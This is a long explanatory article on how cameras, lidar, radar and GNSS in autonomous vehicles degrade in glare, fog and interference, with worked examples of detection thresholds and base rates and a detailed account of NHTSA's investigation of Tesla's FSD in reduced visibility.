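# Sensor degradation and false detections in deployed autonomous vehicles and weapons

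## How machines sense their surroundings, and how sensing goes wrong

Sensor degradation is a loss of quality in a machine's measurements of its surroundings, caused by weather, light, dirt, wear or interference. A false detection is a report of an object that is not there. Both matter most in machines that act on their measurements without a human check, or after a person has had only seconds to check them. These include self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems, drones, ships and aircraft on automatic steering, guided missiles, and air-defence systems. Although these machines differ greatly in purpose and price, most of them turn a physical signal into an action through similar steps, and those steps fail in similar ways.

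### From a signal to a decision

Autonomous vehicles and weapons rely mainly on five instruments. A camera records the brightness and colour of light from each direction, but software has to estimate distance from the geometry of the picture. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and builds up a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance and direction of whatever reflects them, and how fast it is approaching or receding. A global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as the American GPS, lets a receiver work out its position and the exact time from timed satellite signals. Inertial navigation works out position from measured acceleration and rotation, starting from a known point. It needs no outside signal, so nobody can jam it, but its small errors add up and the computed position drifts.

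Manufacturers disagree about how many types of sensor a car needs. Tesla relies on cameras alone, while the robotaxi company Waymo and most other manufacturers combine several types, as Weißenberg (2026) describes in *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* ("camera versus sensor fusion").

Suppose an automated car is approaching a broken-down car in a motorway lane at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). Its camera takes perhaps ten frames a second, so the car travels about 3 metres between frames. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a review of how cameras, lidar and radar fail, used recordings from a research vehicle whose camera and lidar both ran at ten frames a second and whose radar ran at four.

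Detection software first searches each frame for patterns that might be objects and gives each candidate a score. A recognition program then classifies the candidate, for example as a vehicle, a pedestrian or a drifting plastic bag, and attaches a confidence score to the label. Next, the software links the detection with those from earlier frames into a track, a running record of one object's position and motion. The track shows whether the car ahead is stopped, since stopped and moving cars look much the same in a single frame. Planning software then predicts where each tracked object will be in the next few seconds and brakes or steers accordingly.

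Sensor fusion combines the output of several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings. It can happen early, on the raw measurements, or late, after each sensor has produced its own list of objects. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes a working late-fusion system in which cameras, lidars and radars each deliver detections independently and a tracking program merges them. The tracker also corrects for the time that detection takes, because rival cars keep moving while the software calculates their positions.

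### Four kinds of trouble

The signal can weaken before it reaches the sensor. Fog scatters the light that cameras and lidar rely on, and a layer of mud on a radar's cover absorbs part of the radio wave. According to the comparison in *ObsDriveBench* (2026), radar works better in bad weather than cameras or lidar but gives only a coarse outline of its surroundings.

A second problem is added noise, where the wanted signal arrives at its usual strength but something else arrives on top of it. Another car's lidar or radar can cause this. Jamming is the deliberate form, in which someone transmits a stronger radio signal so that the receiver loses the wanted one. Official usage is slightly wider, and *Best Practices for Airport GPS Disruption Resiliency*, the Aviation Cyber Initiative's guide for American airports, also counts accidental interference and solar flares as jamming.

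Spoofing means sending a forged signal that the receiver accepts as real, so that it reports a false position. Satellite navigation is vulnerable to jamming because its signals are weak and easily drowned out, and to spoofing because civilian signals have mostly carried no proof of origin. Most devices "blindly trust" the signals they receive, according to *GPS Interference*, a briefing note from the FAA, the American aviation regulator. The Aviation Cyber Initiative puts the cost of jamming equipment at under $100 and of spoofing equipment at under $1,000.

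Software can misinterpret a sensor signal even when the signal is clean. For example, if a van has a photograph of a cyclist on its back, a recognition program may report a real cyclist even when the camera image is sharp and well lit.

Radar ghosts are hard to classify under this scheme. A radar wave can bounce off a wall or guard rail before it returns, causing the radar to place an object where there is none. The echo is real, not forged, but the software did not allow for the route it took, so it probably belongs with the misread signals. Classifying the failures is still worth some effort because their remedies have little in common. A wiper can clear mud but cannot stop a forged signal, and more training images will not restore a laser pulse that never came back.

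### Failures that the system notices and failures that it does not

When the system's software detects a sensing failure, the system can warn a driver, switch to another sensor or stop, but if the failure goes undetected, it keeps issuing wrong reports in the usual form.

Aircraft systems generally detect the effects of jamming and often alert the crew, but current systems do not detect spoofing automatically and give no specific alert for it, according to *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), by CANSO, the trade body of air traffic control providers. This is because a heavily jammed receiver produces no position, while a spoofed one produces a false position in the right format, which cannot be recognised as false from the number alone.

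On road vehicles, too, it is easy to notice when a camera stops sending pictures, but harder when it keeps sending its last good one. Possenti and colleagues, who also wrote a program that injects 94 kinds of fault into recorded sensor data, model a silent camera failure this way. They model late frames too, with delays of 0.1 to 0.8 seconds for cameras and lidar. At 30 metres per second, a picture 0.8 seconds old shows the broken-down car 24 metres further away than it now is. Checking the time stamps would reveal either fault, but not a sensor that vibration or heat has shifted slightly out of line. Each sensor still appears healthy on its own, and only comparing them reveals the misalignment.

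Bad weather such as fog can degrade a camera's view even when the camera is working properly. ISO 26262 covers hazards from equipment that malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers hazards from equipment that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. A self-test designed to find malfunctions will pass a working camera that is looking into fog. Degradation detection software therefore judges whether the sensors can still see well enough, and warns or hands over control if they cannot. This software can itself miss degradation or raise false alarms. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021), which proposes a lightweight monitor of this type, acknowledges that a less precise monitor raises more false alarms, which directly reduce the time the system is available.

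*Failing to Learn* (2017) observes that test drivers easily flag false detections, because the car stops or swerves for nothing. A missed object often has no visible consequence, as when an undetected pedestrian stays on the pavement, so records that depend on drivers' complaints will tend to undercount misses. The paper adds that little work had gone into finding misses automatically, although the best detectors of the time missed objects far more often than they detected ones that weren't there.

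### Misses, false detections and the threshold between them

A miss is a real object that the system does not report, or reports too late to act on. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* notes that a large position error can count as both a miss and a phantom. For example, if the software places a real car 10 metres to the left of its true position, it has missed the real car and reported a phantom one.

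False detections and missed objects are linked by the detection threshold, the score above which the system treats a signal as an object. Some patches of empty road look a little like a vehicle and score high, and some vehicles are hard to make out and score low, so no threshold separates vehicles from empty road perfectly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that patches of empty road score 0 on average and patches with a vehicle score 3, and that both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that fog lowers the average score for vehicles to 2 and doesn't change the scores for empty road.

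| Detection threshold | Empty patches reported as vehicles | Vehicles missed in clear air | Vehicles missed in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 50% | 84.1% |

Raising the threshold reduces false detections but increases misses, and no setting avoids this tradeoff. Only a wider gap between the two averages reduces both errors, which takes a better sensor or better software. Fog narrows the gap. At a threshold of 2, it triples the misses but leaves false detections unchanged, so an engineer who monitored only false detections would not notice the problem. Noise makes the scores vary more, which increases both kinds of error. Many radars automatically raise the threshold as background noise rises, which keeps the rate of false detections steady but increases misses.

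Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) measures the two kinds in different units. For a persistent false detection, it adds up the speed the car loses by slowing down. For a missed object, it calculates the hardest braking the car would need once it detects the object. On two public driving datasets, these measures and a related one for steering put 65% to 93% of perception errors below the levels the researchers chose as critical, so a bare count of errors is a poor guide to danger. The researchers offer the measures for sorting through failures, not as a substitute for testing a whole vehicle.

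### Waiting for a second and third look

Designers can suppress false detections simply by checking whether the object is still there in the next frame. A detector that examines ten frames a second examines 36,000 an hour. If it produces one false detection per 100,000 frames, a phantom appears about every 2.8 hours of driving, which is far too often for a car that brakes hard each time. Requiring three detections in a row before the system acts would make phantoms much rarer if the errors are independent, meaning that an error in one frame makes an error in the next no more likely. The chance of three false detections in a row would then be one in 100,000 cubed, or one in 10<sup>15</sup>, which works out to about one phantom in three million years of driving.

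Requiring three successes in a row delays the confirmation of a real object. If the detector picks out the object every time, the third look comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 6 metres in that time. The delay is longer when the sensors are performing badly. If fog reduces the detector's success to one look in two, a run of three successes takes 14 looks on average, and the last look comes 1.3 seconds and 39 metres after the first.

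Briefly losing an object can also delay braking, because the tracker may restart its count of the detections needed to confirm the object. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated such losses by briefly removing the car ahead from the perception data. On a motorway, gaps of more than 0.4 seconds (four frames at ten frames per second) led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. The crashes happened after the car ahead had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. In stop-and-go traffic there were fewer collisions, but the cars came within a metre of each other in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% with normal perception. The percentages come from simulations of one controller and do not carry over to real roads, but the same delay could plausibly occur wherever a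 tracker drops objects quickly and confirms them slowly.

The bigger weakness is that the three-million-year figure assumes false detections in successive frames are independent. Low sun that produces a phantom in one frame is still there a tenth of a second later. If a false detection has a 90% chance of recurring in the next frame, 81% of false detections pass the three-in-a-row test, and the phantom that came every 2.8 hours now comes about every 3.5 hours.

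Researchers who model perception errors have largely stopped assuming that errors in successive frames are independent. The driving simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) generate misses with a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of missing an object in one frame depends on whether the software missed it in the previous frame. Misses then come in runs, as they do when a tracker loses an object for a while. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to argue that a perception component is safe, starts from a hazard and works back to the perception errors that could cause it. Its example is a left turn across oncoming traffic. One wrong position for the oncoming car does little harm, but several in a row give a wrong speed, and the automated car turns when it should have waited. The probability of such a run depends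 on the conditions as well as the error rate for single frames, because a single cause such as rain or snow can produce errors in many frames in a row.

Adding a second sensor partly solves the problem. Sun that blinds a camera does not affect a radar's distance measurements, and checking for misses and phantoms requires a redundant source. But this again assumes that the sensors fail independently. Possenti and colleagues find that assumption reasonable for a single environmental cause like the sun, but unreliable when software delays the data before fusion, when sensors have shifted out of alignment, or when two faults combine, as when moisture enters a cracked lens. Fusion software can also rely so heavily on one sensor that the other cannot make up for its errors. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five fusion designs against eight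 ways of corrupting the camera image and three ways of corrupting the radar data. Even moderate damage to the camera image severely reduced performance, although the radar was available throughout. Damage to the radar data mattered much less, largely because the designs gave the radar little weight.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Even a detector with a very low error rate will produce mostly false alarms if the thing it watches for almost never happens. Suppose that a telescope records a million radio signals of which ten are artificial, and that a program sorts them with an error rate of 0.1%. This is the worked example in *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012). The program will almost certainly flag all ten. It will also flag about 1,000 of the 999,990 natural signals, so a signal that it flags has about a 1% chance of being artificial. In general, if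 a share *r* of cases is real, the detector catches a share *h* of the real ones and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the chance that a given alarm is real is

*rh* / (*rh* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

When *r* is much smaller than *f*, the result is close to *rh*/*f*, and improving *h* hardly helps.

The same problem affects detection of the approaching car in the earlier example. If a driver meets a real obstacle that demands emergency braking once in 1,000 hours, a detector with one false detection every 2.8 hours produces 360 false alarms for each real obstacle. Even if the detector never misses, only one alarm in 361 is real. For half the alarms to be real, false detections would have to fall to one in 36 million looks. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued that collisions are so rare that only a small proportion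 of collision warnings will be true, even in a sensitive system with few false alarms. They also noted that drivers dislike false warnings. A driver who has learned to ignore warnings benefits little from a real one.

Some fields can tolerate the imbalance. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, a 2022 paper on detecting malicious computer commands, recommends accepting many false alarms and having human analysts review them, because a stricter setting would miss real attacks. An emergency-braking system has no time for such review, since it must act in less than a second or two.

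### Operating conditions and distribution shift

Any figure for missed or false detections applies to a particular set of operating conditions. Engineers define these conditions as the roads, weather, light and interference for which they design a system. For road vehicles, they are called the operational design domain. Under guidance from the University of York on autonomous systems, a vehicle must detect when it is no longer within these conditions and then reach a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk.

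In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules require vehicles to drive at least as well as a competent human, and require continued monitoring once the vehicles are in use. The draft required manufacturers to describe each system's operating conditions, including weather and lighting, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) by the law firm Sidley.

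A written description of operating conditions can still leave out differences that affect how well the software works. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a program was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. A maker may list "light rain" among the operating conditions but have collected its rainy pictures by day, on city streets. Light rain at night on a country road is then within the stated conditions but missing from the program's data. Extra sensors do not solve this, because all of them may deliver clean signals from a scene unlike any in that data. Weißenberg finds that neither Tesla's vehicles nor those with many sensor types recognise unusual situations reliably. Distribution shift is also hard for a vehicle to detect. Instruments can measure rain and darkness, but none can measure how unfamiliar a scene is, and a recognition program may assign high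 confidence to its answer about an object unlike anything in its training data.

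## Driver assistance blinded by glare, fog and dust: the Tesla investigation

Low sun, fog and blowing dust are ordinary driving conditions that usually show in a camera's images, so a car that relies on cameras should recognise them and warn its driver. Since October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating whether Tesla's driver-assistance system, sold as Full Self-Driving (FSD), does this. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates by itself, but the driver must supervise it at all times and take over when it fails.

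### What glare and fog do to a camera

A camera sensor is a grid of pixels, each of which builds up electric charge as light falls on it. A pixel can hold only a limited charge, and once it is full, or saturated, it cannot record any more light. The electronics also add a little random noise when they read the charge, which hides very faint signals. A pixel's dynamic range is the ratio of the brightest to the faintest signal it can record in one exposure.

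When a car drives towards a low sun, the scene can contain a wider range of brightness than its camera can capture in one exposure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pixel can hold 10,000 electrons and that reading it adds noise of about 5 electrons. In a normal exposure, the road ahead gives 1,000 electrons and the shaded back of the next car gives 500. The sky around the sun would give 200,000, so it comes out plain white. Shortening the exposure twentyfold preserves detail in the sky, but the road then gives only 50 electrons and the car 25. The difference between them falls from 500 electrons to 25. Noise falls less, from about 32 electrons to about 9, because light arrives at random and its count varies by roughly the square root. The difference between car and road therefore drops from about sixteen times the noise to about three.

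Cameras made for cars combine long and short exposures to record a wider range of brightness. This prevents much of the saturation but does not remove stray light, which is sunlight that scatters off dust on the windscreen and surfaces inside the lens and spreads over the picture. Suppose that in the normal exposure a pixel showing the road collects 1,000 electrons and one showing the car collects 500, so the car is 50% darker. If stray light adds 4,000 electrons to every pixel, the totals become 5,000 and 4,500, and the car is only 10% darker. Changing the exposure cannot restore the lost contrast, because the stray light and the useful light reach the sensor together.

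Fog also lowers contrast, by an amount that depends on distance. Each metre of fog scatters away a fixed share of the light coming from an object and replaces it with daylight scattered from elsewhere. If *L*<sub>0</sub> is the object's brightness close up and *A* is the brightness of the fog, the camera at distance *d* receives

*L* = *L*<sub>0</sub>·exp(−β*d*) + *A*·(1 − exp(−β*d*))

where β measures how thick the fog is. The object's contrast against the fog behind it is the difference between *L* and *A*, divided by *A*. Putting in the expression for *L* gives

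*C* = *C*<sub>0</sub>·exp(−β*d*)

where *C*<sub>0</sub> is the contrast close up. A common definition of visibility is the distance at which contrast falls to 2% of that value, which makes β equal to 3.912 divided by the visibility. For a visibility of 200 metres, β is about 0.0196 per metre, and about 14% of the contrast remains at 100 metres.

| Distance to the object | Contrast left, visibility 1,000 m | Contrast left, visibility 200 m | Contrast left, visibility 100 m |
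|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 82% | 38% | 14% |
| 100 m | 68% | 14% | 2% |
| 150 m | 56% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 200 m | 46% | 2% | 0.04% |

Suppose a car has a contrast of 50% close up and the software needs 10% to detect it. In 200-metre visibility, the software detects the car at 82 metres. A vehicle travelling at 30 metres per second and braking firmly (at 7 metres per second squared) needs 64 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before the brakes act. An automatic system that reacts in half a second needs 79 metres and stops just in time. A driver who takes over after two seconds needs 124 metres and hits the car. In 100-metre visibility, the detection distance halves to 41 metres, and neither would stop in time.

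The same law applies to airborne dust, although a car can drive from clear air into a dense cloud within a second or two. Low sun makes both fog and dust worse because the particles scatter much of the light forwards, towards drivers and cameras facing the sun. In all these conditions, distant objects fade first. The nearest stretch of road may still look normal, so software that only has to follow the lane can keep working until the car reaches something the software should have detected much earlier.

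### From radar and cameras to cameras alone

Car radar uses wavelengths that pass through fog and dust with little loss, and sunlight does not dazzle it. Tesla stopped fitting forward radar in May 2021 and dropped short-range ultrasonic sensors the following year, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). Some Tesla engineers reportedly warned that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes, and chief executive Elon Musk overruled them.

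Musk argued that radar "reduces signal/noise", as he put it in messages to Electrek's editor, and that cameras alone would be safer than cameras with radar. He had some grounds for this, because ordinary car radar of that period measured distance and speed well but direction poorly, so it had trouble telling a stopped car from a sign above the road. When radar and camera disagree, the software has to choose between them, and a wrong choice can make the car brake unnecessarily. Musk conceded in the same messages that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed. Electrek's editor replied that it did, and Musk did not respond on that point.

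The argument wrongly treats the camera's quality as fixed. Radar may add more confusion than information on a clear day, when the camera already gives a good picture. In glare or fog, the camera's signal degrades sharply while the radar's hardly changes, so radar becomes more useful relative to the camera. Even so, the old radar would not have prevented every crash of this kind. Many systems of that generation ignored echoes from stationary objects to avoid braking for signs and bridges, so they would have helped more with a slow-moving car ahead than with a parked one.

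When Tesla began to remove radar, it also developed degradation detection software and sent it to new and existing cars. Without radar, all of the cars' long-range forward sensors depended on visible light, so safety in poor visibility depended heavily on the software detecting the problem and the driver responding to its warning.

### The crashes and what NHTSA found

NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 on 17 October 2024, after receiving four reports of Teslas that crashed with FSD engaged after entering an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. The reports were made under a standing order that requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving automated driving. One crash killed a pedestrian and another reportedly injured someone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), which opened the evaluation, put the number of vehicles concerned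 at 2,410,002.

The fatal crash happened near Rimrock, Arizona, just after 5 p.m. on 27 November 2023, according to a state police account reported by KQED, a Californian public broadcaster. (NHTSA dates it to 28 November, possibly because 5 p.m. in Arizona is midnight in Universal Time.) An earlier collision between two vehicles had blocked the left lane of Interstate 17, and two people had left their stopped Toyota 4Runner to direct traffic around it. A Tesla Model Y then hit the Toyota and one of the two people, a 71-year-old woman, who died at the scene. *NHTSA’s investigation into Tesla “full self-driving” has link to Arizona* quotes a report in which the police attributed the collision to the sun in the Tesla driver's eyes. Bloomberg later published footage that, as Futurism describes it, shows the car heading into a blinding sunset and veering left as a man waves at it.

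If the police are right, the sun blinded the driver as well as degrading the camera's view. This matters for any system that relies on a person as its backup, because a backup helps only to the extent that it fails at different times from the main sensor, and human eyes depend on the same light as a camera. A driver can lower the sun visor, slow down, or guess from a waving figure that something is wrong. But when the camera most needs help, the driver often cannot see well either, so an early warning is more valuable than it would be for a fault that affected only the camera.

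On 18 March 2026 NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The case had grown to nine crashes, with one death and one recorded injury, and to an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. According to the closing summary, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD either did not detect that its view had deteriorated or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or never detected it.

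When FSD lost track of the lead vehicle, it lost the information it needed to brake, and the driver had little or no notice of this. The missing warning might have been harmless if FSD had still been tracking the car ahead.

Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. Tesla later told NHTSA that, by its analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been on the cars at the time. This is a weak claim, since affecting a crash could mean anything from preventing it to showing a warning half a second sooner. By Tesla's own analysis, the update would apparently not have changed the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. In the document opening the engineering analysis, NHTSA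 extended its concern to the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated".

Nobody can calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. There may also be more cases. Tesla's letters asking for confidentiality mention NHTSA requests in December 2025 for data on 22 reported incidents and in March 2026 for data on eight, and NHTSA still had six recent incidents to examine when the engineering analysis began. A rate would also require knowing how far FSD has driven in glare, fog and dust, and a comparison would require knowing how often human drivers crash in the same conditions. The evidence shows one way FSD fails, but not whether it is more or less dangerous than an unassisted driver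 in those conditions.

### Software that judges its own view

NHTSA changed its description of the alleged defect between opening the case and upgrading it. In 2024 it described a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. By 2026 it described a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. No camera works in every fog, so a manufacturer can more reasonably promise that the car will recognise when its cameras no longer work well enough than that they will always work.

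A detector of this kind is a classifier that sorts camera images into usable and degraded. Engineers train it on labelled examples, or have it measure signs such as the share of saturated pixels, the sharpness of edges or the distance at which lane markings disappear. Like an object detector, it has a threshold, and it can miss a degraded image or wrongly flag a usable one.

The list of detected objects does little to distinguish a road hidden by fog from an empty road, because both produce an empty list. The classifier has to judge from the picture whether a car would be visible if it were there. It also has to judge early, because an alert that comes a second before impact is in practice a miss. In the example with 200-metre visibility, a driver needs 124 metres to stop but the hidden car appears at 82 metres, so the fog has to trigger the alert before the car comes into view.

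Early and sensitive warnings produce many false alarms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the view is dangerously degraded in 1% of the minutes that people drive with the system on. If a detector catches 90% of those minutes and wrongly flags 2% of the others, only 31% of its alerts are right. If the manufacturer raises the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags only 0.2% of the other minutes, and the catch rate falls to 60%, then 75% of the alerts are right. Drivers would probably much prefer the second version, but it gives no warning in 40% of the dangerous minutes. A company that judged its software by complaints about needless alerts would tend to raise the threshold.

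In November 2024, NHTSA wrote in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* that drivers in the four original crashes may not have known they were responsible for selecting the operational design domain, which in practice means deciding whether a road is too foggy or too bright for FSD. To decide that well, a driver would need to know how far the cameras can detect a car in the present light, and only the software has any measurement of that.

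### The information request of July 2026

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests, with replies due on 12 August and fines of up to $27,874 a day for failing to answer. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) is a useful guide to what an outsider would need to know to judge such a system. For instance, NHTSA asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured area once it comes into view, and how long after that the alert and any disengagement follow. Those figures could replace the invented numbers in the stopping-distance calculation above.

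The request that attracted the most attention is for all communications, technical reports and test records related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla submitted during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA considers the document relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras alone. The document is not public, but Electrek guesses that it "almost certainly" contains an analysis showing that radar catches situations that cameras miss. Such an analysis would fit the title and would be damaging, because it would suggest that Tesla knew of the gap when it sold the cars. But the document could also be a proposal that Tesla tested and rejected, or a study of a few incidents, and NHTSA's interest in it doesn't establish what it concludes.

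NHTSA also asks for the studies behind a 2024 change to Tesla's "FSD Degraded" alert, and for any measurements of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond. Tesla changed the message from red to yellow and removed the chime, so a driver looking at a phone or out of the side window would now miss it. Tesla's reason is not public. It may have wanted to spare drivers an alarm that sounded too often, which is a real concern, but a more accurate detector would have been a better remedy because a quieter alert is also easier to miss when it is correct.

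Some alerts may not reach the driver. For each crash, NHTSA wants the number of visibility alerts in three categories: visual, visual with sound, and "non-driver facing". If the records contain many of the last kind, the software had detected the degradation but Tesla had chosen not to show it to the driver. That would be much easier to correct than a classifier that misclassifies fog as clear air.

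In the letter, NHTSA names two versions of the detector, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, it asks for the threshold, the counts of correct alarms, false alarms, correct non-alarms and misses, and the number of training images that showed fog, glare or airborne dust. The image counts would help assess the risk of distribution shift, because a detector trained mostly on rain and dirty lenses could score well in Tesla's own tests and still fail in a dust cloud at sunset.

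NHTSA also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false detections in poor visibility and the braking they cause. Needless braking is a frequent complaint about driver assistance, and manufacturers have good reasons to reduce it. More training examples or better labels can reduce both false detections and misses, but raising the detection threshold reduces false detections while increasing misses. NHTSA mentions both methods in its letter and asks Tesla to describe any increase in misses that followed.

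NHTSA also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk. For each, it asks whether the statement matches what the system can do by design and in practice, and whether it implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", in reply to a video of someone using it in poor visibility. In another, Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". He was replying to a post with a video that said FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. When a driver asked whether he could text while using one version of FSD, Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes".

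A video of a successful drive through a snowstorm shows that the system can do it at least once, but not how often it fails, and people post few videos of times when the system misses something without consequence. The same problem affects Tesla's statement that its fleet covers half a million miles every 3.5 minutes and that FSD can therefore react safely to any scenario, "no matter how rare". That much driving supplies many examples to learn from, but does not show that the software has learned the right response to each of them, and Tesla told NHTSA that it could not even identify all the relevant crashes uniformly.

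The claims can also weaken Tesla's warnings, because a driver who believes that the car copes with whiteouts has little reason to take over in one. Tesla states in a website footnote that FSD requires active supervision, and its manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. In a 2025 email to Tesla, Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked how the company reconciled those instructions with public promises such as an update that would "reduce the need for driver attention".

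### What direct photon counting could fix

Tesla's main technical answer to glare is a feature it calls direct photon counting. According to NHTSA, Tesla described it in public statements, including an earnings call in April 2025, as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. More than a year later, the agency was still asking for a technical description and a list of the cars and software versions that have it.

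The name seems to mean that the driving software works from the sensor's raw measurements rather than a finished picture. Ordinary cameras process those measurements into an image that looks good to people, which discards information. In the earlier example with the short exposure, the road gave 50 electrons and the car 25. If a processor divides the pixel's whole range of 10,000 electrons into 256 equal steps of grey, each step covers 39 electrons. The car and the road then both come out black or at most one step apart, although their raw values differ by a factor of two. Real processors lose less than this because they give more steps to dark tones, but a program trained on raw values could avoid the remaining loss.

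Raw data can also help with stray light. In the normal exposure with 4,000 extra electrons in every pixel, the car and the road still differ by 500 electrons, seven times the random variation of about 71. A person might find the picture washed out, but software could use that difference. So Tesla's claim has a sound physical basis for moderate glare.

It does not extend to all glare. Software cannot recover detail from a saturated pixel, because the pixel's count has already reached its maximum. If the camera avoids saturation by shortening the exposure twentyfold and stray light is also present, the car and the road differ by 25 electrons, against a random variation of about 17. Averaging over a hundred pixels would reduce that variation tenfold and make the car distinguishable again. This would help greatly with a nearby car, which covers thousands of pixels, but less with a distant pedestrian,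 who covers few. "Eliminates" is therefore too strong for a camera pointed at a low sun through a dusty windscreen.

In fog and dust the gain is even smaller, and the claim reported by NHTSA concerns only glare. If raw data let the software detect objects at half the contrast it needed before, the detection range would grow by a fixed distance, ln 2 divided by β, because contrast falls exponentially with distance. That is a useful 35 metres when visibility is 200 metres, but only 9 metres, or about a third of a second at motorway speed, when visibility is 50 metres. Raw data also does not help when the lens is covered. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that condensation can form between a Tesla camera's lens and its outer cover, and that the system sometimes does not detect it, but gives no figures.

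A system with better cameras still needs to detect when their view is degraded. Better cameras change the point at which the view becomes unusable, so the detector's threshold has to change too. If engineers relax the threshold because the cameras can handle more glare, and the same setting also governs fog, the detector will miss more fog. NHTSA asks whether Tesla adjusted its thresholds when it introduced photon counting, and whether the feature would have improved detection in each of the crashes.

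### After the August deadline

On 5 August, Tesla asked for six more weeks to answer eight of NHTSA's 24 requests, which were due on 12 August. NHTSA agreed the next day and moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The postponed requests include those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the details of each crash, the history of driver alerts and the reduction of false braking. The replies on detection distances, the yellow alert, the error counts of the two failsafe programs and the public claims were still due in August.

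As of early December 2026, it appears that Tesla has not recalled FSD over poor visibility and NHTSA has not closed its investigation. According to Electrek, NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would put the end of this one at about September 2027 or earlier. The agency then either closes the case or presses for a recall.

Tesla's replies may stay secret. When it answered the first round of questions, it asked NHTSA to keep the marked material confidential "in perpetuity". Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) argues that competitors could use the information to improve their own vehicles and that "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later reply has no public version. A trial over the Arizona death might have made some of the evidence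 public, but Tesla settled that lawsuit. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reported the settlement the day before NHTSA sent its 24 requests. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that Tesla has said it changed the cameras on older vehicles and continues to work with regulators.

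## Robotaxis in rain, fog, snow and flood

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs its cars without a driver, so nobody at the wheel can take over when visibility drops. Its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. How much these sensors help in bad weather depends on which ones still work.

### What weather does to lidar

A lidar pulse passes through the fog twice, on its way to an object and on its way back. Fog reduces the echo from an object at distance *R* to exp(−2β*R*) of its strength in clear air, where β is the same measure of fog thickness used for camera contrast. When visibility is 200 metres, an object 100 metres away returns about 2% of the light it would return in clear air.

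Echoes weaken with distance even in clear air, because the object scatters the light in many directions and the lidar collects a smaller share of it from further away. For an object wide enough to intercept the whole beam, the echo falls with the square of the distance. With fog included, its strength is proportional to

exp(−2β*R*) / *R*²

Suppose a lidar can detect a dark car up to 200 metres away in clear air (an invented figure). Its range for the same car in fog is then the distance *R*, in metres, at which *R*·exp(β*R*) equals 200, where β is the fog's extinction coefficient per metre.

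| Visibility | Echo left from 100 m, compared with clear air | Distance at which the lidar detects a dark car |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 100% | 200 m |
| 1,000 m | 46% | 123 m |
| 200 m | 2% | 61 m |
| 100 m | 0.04% | 41 m |

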